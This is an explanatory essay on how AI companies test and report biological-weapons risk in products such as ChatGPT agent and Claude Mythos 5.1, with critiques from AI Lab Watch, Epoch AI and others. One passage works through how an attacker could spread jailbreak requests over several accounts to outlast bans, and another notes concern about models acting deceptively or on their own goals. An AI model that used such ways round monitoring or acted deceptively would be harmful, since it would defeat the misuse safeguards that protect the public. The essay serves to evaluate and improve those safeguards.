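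In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised OpenAI that February for releasing deep research without a safety report. But in July he endorsed the High rating and the reasoning behind it, arguing that a company should adopt safeguards when it might need them, without waiting for proof that it does. He added that if nothing then goes wrong, that doesn't show the safeguards were a mistake.

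He also thought it significant that OpenAI had joined Anthropic, because he found it implausible that OpenAI's caution was paranoia or marketing, as a sceptic might say of Anthropic's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two companies rely on some of the same tests and outside specialists. Still, the safeguards annoy paying customers, and a company that privately thought the risk imaginary would have little reason to build them.

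### Why not o3, and would the safeguards hold?

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, accepted that ChatGPT agent might meaningfully help novices but complained that OpenAI had said so too late. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about their own specialties, and OpenAI never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful help.

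AI Lab Watch was right that OpenAI owed readers an explanation. OpenAI could reply that answering virology questions is very different from guiding a beginner through an experiment, and that its rules, unlike Anthropic's, didn't require it to rule out danger. But ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on most of OpenAI's biology questions, so OpenAI could defend o3's lower rating only by pointing to the agent's better literature search or by saying it had become more cautious between April and July.

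The High rating also changed what OpenAI had to prove. AI Lab Watch said the safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, meaning OpenAI now argued that the product was safe because of its protections rather than because the model lacked dangerous abilities. AI Lab Watch considered the refusal training and the monitor moderately robust. It was less sure how to interpret the attacks by outside testers, because OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses they found and nobody could say how hard it would be to find another.

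It argued that the weakest part of OpenAI's case for accepting the remaining risk was the assumption that users couldn't keep a jailbreak working. It also questioned whether bans would help much, since a banned user can open another account. An attacker who makes 200 dangerous requests from one account, each with a 1% chance of leading to a ban, will probably lose the account before finishing. If the attacker spreads the requests evenly over ten accounts, each account has about an 82% chance of surviving its 20 requests. OpenAI would ban about two of the ten, and the attacker would still get most of the answers.

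OpenAI tries to recognise people who use several accounts. If it can link a person's accounts, most of the advantage of having ten of them disappears. OpenAI hasn't published any test of how well it can link them.

AI Lab Watch's other main concern was model theft. OpenAI's framework requires strong security for a High model as well as safeguards against misuse, because a thief could run a stolen model without monitors and retrain it not to refuse. The card had one paragraph on security, which AI Lab Watch called "vacuous", and it was unclear whether OpenAI was claiming to have met its own standard. A company could say whether it meets the standard without describing its defences, which it has good reason to keep secret. AI Lab Watch conceded that even this would be of limited use, because the standard is too vague for outsiders to check the claim.

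AI Lab Watch rated OpenAI's work on ChatGPT agent as similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than any other company's. It was less worried about misuse of the product than about model theft and AI systems that pursue their own goals. It criticised OpenAI for apparently skipping tests for deceptive behaviour that the company had run on earlier models.

### Weak tests as a reason for caution

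The research group Epoch AI looked at the biology tests of eight AI companies soon after Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, and that Anthropic's precaution was "largely justified".

Epoch AI found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models scored close to the maximum on two of the three most common sets. Epoch AI thought the third, SecureBio's virology test, was much more informative because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to look up. Epoch AI was unimpressed by ProtocolQA because a real attacker could read the correct published procedure.

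The companies described most of the other tests in so little detail that Epoch AI could only take their word for what the tests measured. For example, it was puzzled by the fivefold threshold in Anthropic's planning trial, which seemed to require a score above 100%. Some secrecy keeps dangerous details away from attackers, but Epoch AI didn't think this could fully explain the missing information, because publishing a test's highest possible score would help nobody make a weapon.

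Its two conclusions are compatible because a low score and a high score are not equally informative. A model that fails an easy biology test probably can't guide a novice, while a model that passes might or might not be able to. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time and a harmless one 70% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

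(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.25.

With these invented numbers, the pass raises the reviewer's estimate only from 20% to 25%, so it is weak evidence of danger. A failure would have lowered the estimate to 4%, which would have reassured the company.

This argument supports caution only for someone who already considers the danger plausible. It also means that a company with poor tests can justify almost any precaution, and nobody can show that it was wrong. Epoch AI recommended gathering better evidence, including through laboratory trials with novices, perhaps every six months. It warned that even these trials might exaggerate the danger by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it because volunteers are less determined than attackers and have less time. Both warnings apply to the trial that Active Site later published.

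Epoch AI also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger means extra work and restrictions. It noted that the card for o3 and o4-mini, which might have answered AI Lab Watch's question about o3, had a much shorter biology section than the cards for o1 and o3-mini. Because each company mostly runs its own tests, readers could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4, although Epoch AI considered the two models about equally capable.

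### Researchers who think the risk overstated

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a research review published in December 2024, concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. It described studies of the subject as new, often speculative and in many cases weak in method and transparency. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, the review came from researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton, the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, and other institutions. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices. The review is therefore poor evidence about models released since, though Epoch AI's complaints show that its criticism of the methods remained relevant.

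According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics mostly doubted that a chatbot could tell people anything a search engine couldn't. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, makes an argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that would apply even if a chatbot could provide new information. She argues that analysts have predicted since the 1980s that one technology after another would put biological weapons within reach of amateurs, and that they keep mistaking instructions for the ability to carry them out.

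Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists designed it at one institute and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce the weapon until some of the designers joined them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. The whole effort took five years, even with trained staff and state support. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains this by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. An AI system could at best supply the knowledge that somebody can put into words.

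She adds that novices can't recognise the critical errors in AI-generated protocols, and that most assessments cover how someone might design or obtain an agent. Making a weapon takes several later stages, which require different skills and can fail in different ways, so a strong result on the first stage may be weak evidence about the whole process.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes a similar case based on laboratory work, comparing biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. A companion essay in the same newsletter, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, and suggests that advocacy groups have an incentive to dwell on worst cases.

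The most direct reply came from RAND. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They study a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, to identify what a technical project needs to succeed. They argue that language models can describe these requirements in words.

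One man's success with chemistry shows that an apprenticeship isn't always necessary, but it doesn't show how often people fail, and living organisms are less predictable than chemicals. The Soviet example has limits too, since a state that wants reliable industrial-scale production faces a harder task than a group that wants to cause one outbreak. Epoch AI added that virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory.

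The historical record is hard for either side to use because one fatal attack in about four decades doesn't show why attacks have been rare. If few people wanted to carry one out, better information would change little. But if the people who wanted to lacked the ability, a product that supplied some of it could matter a great deal.

The sceptics are more convincing when they doubt that a complete beginner could succeed with AI than when they doubt its value to trained people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, though they would still have to do the laboratory work. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI also expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would prefer governments to strengthen export controls and treaty inspections, and to study what working scientists achieve with AI,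 rather than start with regulation. This approach is compatible with a company monitoring its own product.

### A 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1

By 2026, Anthropic already treated several Claude models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The remaining question was whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon, a threshold Anthropic calls CB-2. Anthropic concluded that it could not. A group of outside researchers reviewed the published evidence and agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold.

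The reviewers were less happy with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. It depended mostly on specialists who tried the model and found its strategic judgement and ideas inadequate. The reviewers thought fewer than ten people might have been involved, and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Such judgements are slow and subjective, and may become impractical as models improve. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had added an automated test for this threshold since May 2026.

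The reviewers suspected that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 too few resources in one automated test of RNA sequence design. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the small units of text it processes. The reviewers priced the tokens at about $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the model's resources. Since models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 could do.

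The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. For some other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, the company had given outsiders a nearly final version to examine. The reviewers wanted someone independent to see the unpublished results and report publicly on whether those results supported the conclusion.

This problem goes beyond one company. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised a discussion in which experts said that testing was falling behind what frontier models could do. They thought biology made this worse because its data are uncertain, its results vary from place to place and much of its practice depends on tacit knowledge.

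### Reports that came after the product

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, and published the system card 23 days later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and still had no model card for it on 9 April.

| Product or model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | The first release was limited to Pro subscribers |
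| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | After 9 April 2025 | The first release was "experimental" |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | None needed |

Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had published no system card for deep research, no account of attempts to break it and no explanation for either omission. Two days earlier, OpenAI had released a system card for o3-mini, a weaker model. He thought the launch went strongly against the spirit of the promises AI companies had made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was also disappointed. He accepted that staged releases have value, but objected that this "doesn't mean anything goes as long as it’s 200/month".

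In a statement to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said that it had tested the early version of o3 behind deep research, put it through its governance reviews and rated it Medium. It said it had also run extra tests on browsing and added safeguards. It promised to publish a system card when it gave access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Mowshowitz understood OpenAI to hold that its duty to publish began with a release to Plus users, free users or outside developers, while its duty to test began earlier.

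OpenAI's distinction has some merit. Fewer people pay $200 a month, each could request only 100 reports, and a small group is easier to watch. But the price wouldn't deter a determined attacker, who could do a lot with 100 reports. OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". The first customers therefore had the product while OpenAI was still doing some of the checks it wanted done before millions of others got access.

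The delay also held back OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning until 25 February, though biosecurity officials could have used it on 2 February.

Google gave a similar explanation. It considered Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental release and planned to publish its model card later, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) contrasts this with Google's promise at the White House to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google had advertised the model as its most capable yet. A company spokesperson said that Google had tested it before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

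Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or a plane that reached the market before its maker had examined its safety. The comparison isn't quite fair to Google, which said it had done the tests and was late only with the report, though outsiders couldn't check this at the time. Google had also promised in Seoul to explain what part governments play in its risk assessments, but it didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American evaluators had seen the model. It later confirmed that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after the release.

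When the card did appear, it was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw a race to the bottom on transparency, according to Fortune. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a longer technical report with the final version. Bankston had already told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept failing to meet their voluntary commitments, lawmakers would have to set requirements the companies couldn't avoid.

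### What the AI Agent Index counted

Many other products had no published report at all. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 widely used AI agents had made public by the end of 2025. They chose the agents from 95 candidates. An agent had to plan and act with limited supervision, change things in its environment and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, easy to set up, and either popular or made by an important company. The final 30 were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 tools for automating office work.

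For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields of information, 8 of them on safety. They used only public material and did no testing of their own, and a second researcher checked every entry. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies gave substantive responses.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. The share was 66% for office tools, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Developers published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found nothing about outside testing for 23. Developers published capability scores for nine agents, but often without matching safety results.

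Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have dedicated system cards. They don't explain the difference, though they may have counted evaluations of Codex and Claude Code that appeared in other documents.

The figure of 135 is easy to misread because Staufer and colleagues recorded information about each agent but left out the features of its underlying model. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers publish biology tests. An empty field therefore means only that the researchers found nothing about that agent. Its model may still have been tested, and the developer may have done private testing. The safety fields also cover matters with little bearing on biological weapons,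 such as whether an agent runs in an isolated environment.

The index has even less information on deep research products. It included only agents that could change things as well as read them, which would exclude a product that only searches and writes. The paper treats deep research as a mode of a larger chat product, and this mode works with much less supervision than ordinary chat. The researchers also used ChatGPT's deep research and similar products from Anthropic and Google to find candidates for their list.

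### Whether a report on a model can cover a product

Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers may get "false assurance from model-only documentation". They argue that an agent's safety depends on its planning, tools, memory and rules of use as well as its model. They concede that if nearly every agent runs on one of three families of models, evaluators can learn a lot by studying those few models closely, which is more realistic than testing every product.

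OpenAI's results give some support to model-level reports. Browsing added only a few points to deep research's score on tacit knowledge, so nearly all the knowledge the test detected was already in the model. But SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent improved on o3 mainly in finding and combining sources. A report based on questions with little to look up would have missed most of that improvement.

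How much a missing product test matters depends on the model's rating. If a company already rates a model High, it has to protect the product anyway, and adding search changes the rating only if it brings the product up to Critical. Readers have most reason to ask for a report on the product when the model falls just below a threshold, because search might push the product over it. Google, for example, placed Gemini 3 Pro below its alert threshold without reporting a test with search.

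A model's safeguards carry over to products built on it less well than its risk ratings do. A search product can draw dangerous material from web pages as well as from its training, and it may reveal information through a query it sends or a file it downloads. OpenAI dealt with this in ChatGPT agent by checking calls to outside tools. Another company that builds a product on the same model may use different monitors, or none, and may not ban users. Perplexity's Comet browser works with very little supervision, yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it, and a model's system card can't substitute for these.

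Mowshowitz had suggested a partial solution in February 2025. He wanted OpenAI to use deep research in all its risk tests of new models, and thought it should have done so with o3-mini. If a company tests each new model with the best search tools it has, one report can cover both the model and the products built on it, at least for capability. The report would go out of date when the company improved the tools, so someone would have to decide how big an improvement requires new tests, but that is much less work than writing a full card for every product.

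### Who checks the companies' work

The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No company earned more than a C+ overall. The top three all got a C+ for risk assessment, which covers dangerous capability tests. OpenAI was slightly ahead in that area because it tested for more kinds of risk and used a wider range of outside testers.

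The panel's criticisms are more useful than its grades. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the panel assessed, which one member called "a big threat vector". Trials of older models exist, but their results may not hold for newer ones. The panel also found that almost no company let independent experts review its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay some of their outside testers, and other companies said little about whether testers were free to publish. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

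Outside testers examine the model, usually for a few weeks and on terms the company has agreed to. An independent reviewer would examine the company's reasoning, for example whether its results justify placing a model below a threshold. AI Lab Watch's question about o3 and the Mythos 5.1 reviewers' request for access to unpublished results both call for this kind of review.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its grades have limits. It relied mostly on public information, so it couldn't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one, and it had to assume that the companies' reports were true. Each panel member decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. A company could also earn a good grade for thorough testing of a very dangerous model, so the grades don't rank the models by risk.

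The panel was harsher about the companies' promises, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. The panel asked OpenAI to set measurable thresholds, to notify the authorities when a model crosses one, and to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group.

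Few outsiders do this kind of detailed checking. When reviewing ChatGPT agent, AI Lab Watch's author knew of no other public reference on companies' dangerous capability tests and their plans for responding to them. According to the Future of Life Institute, that reference site was last updated on 1 September 2025.
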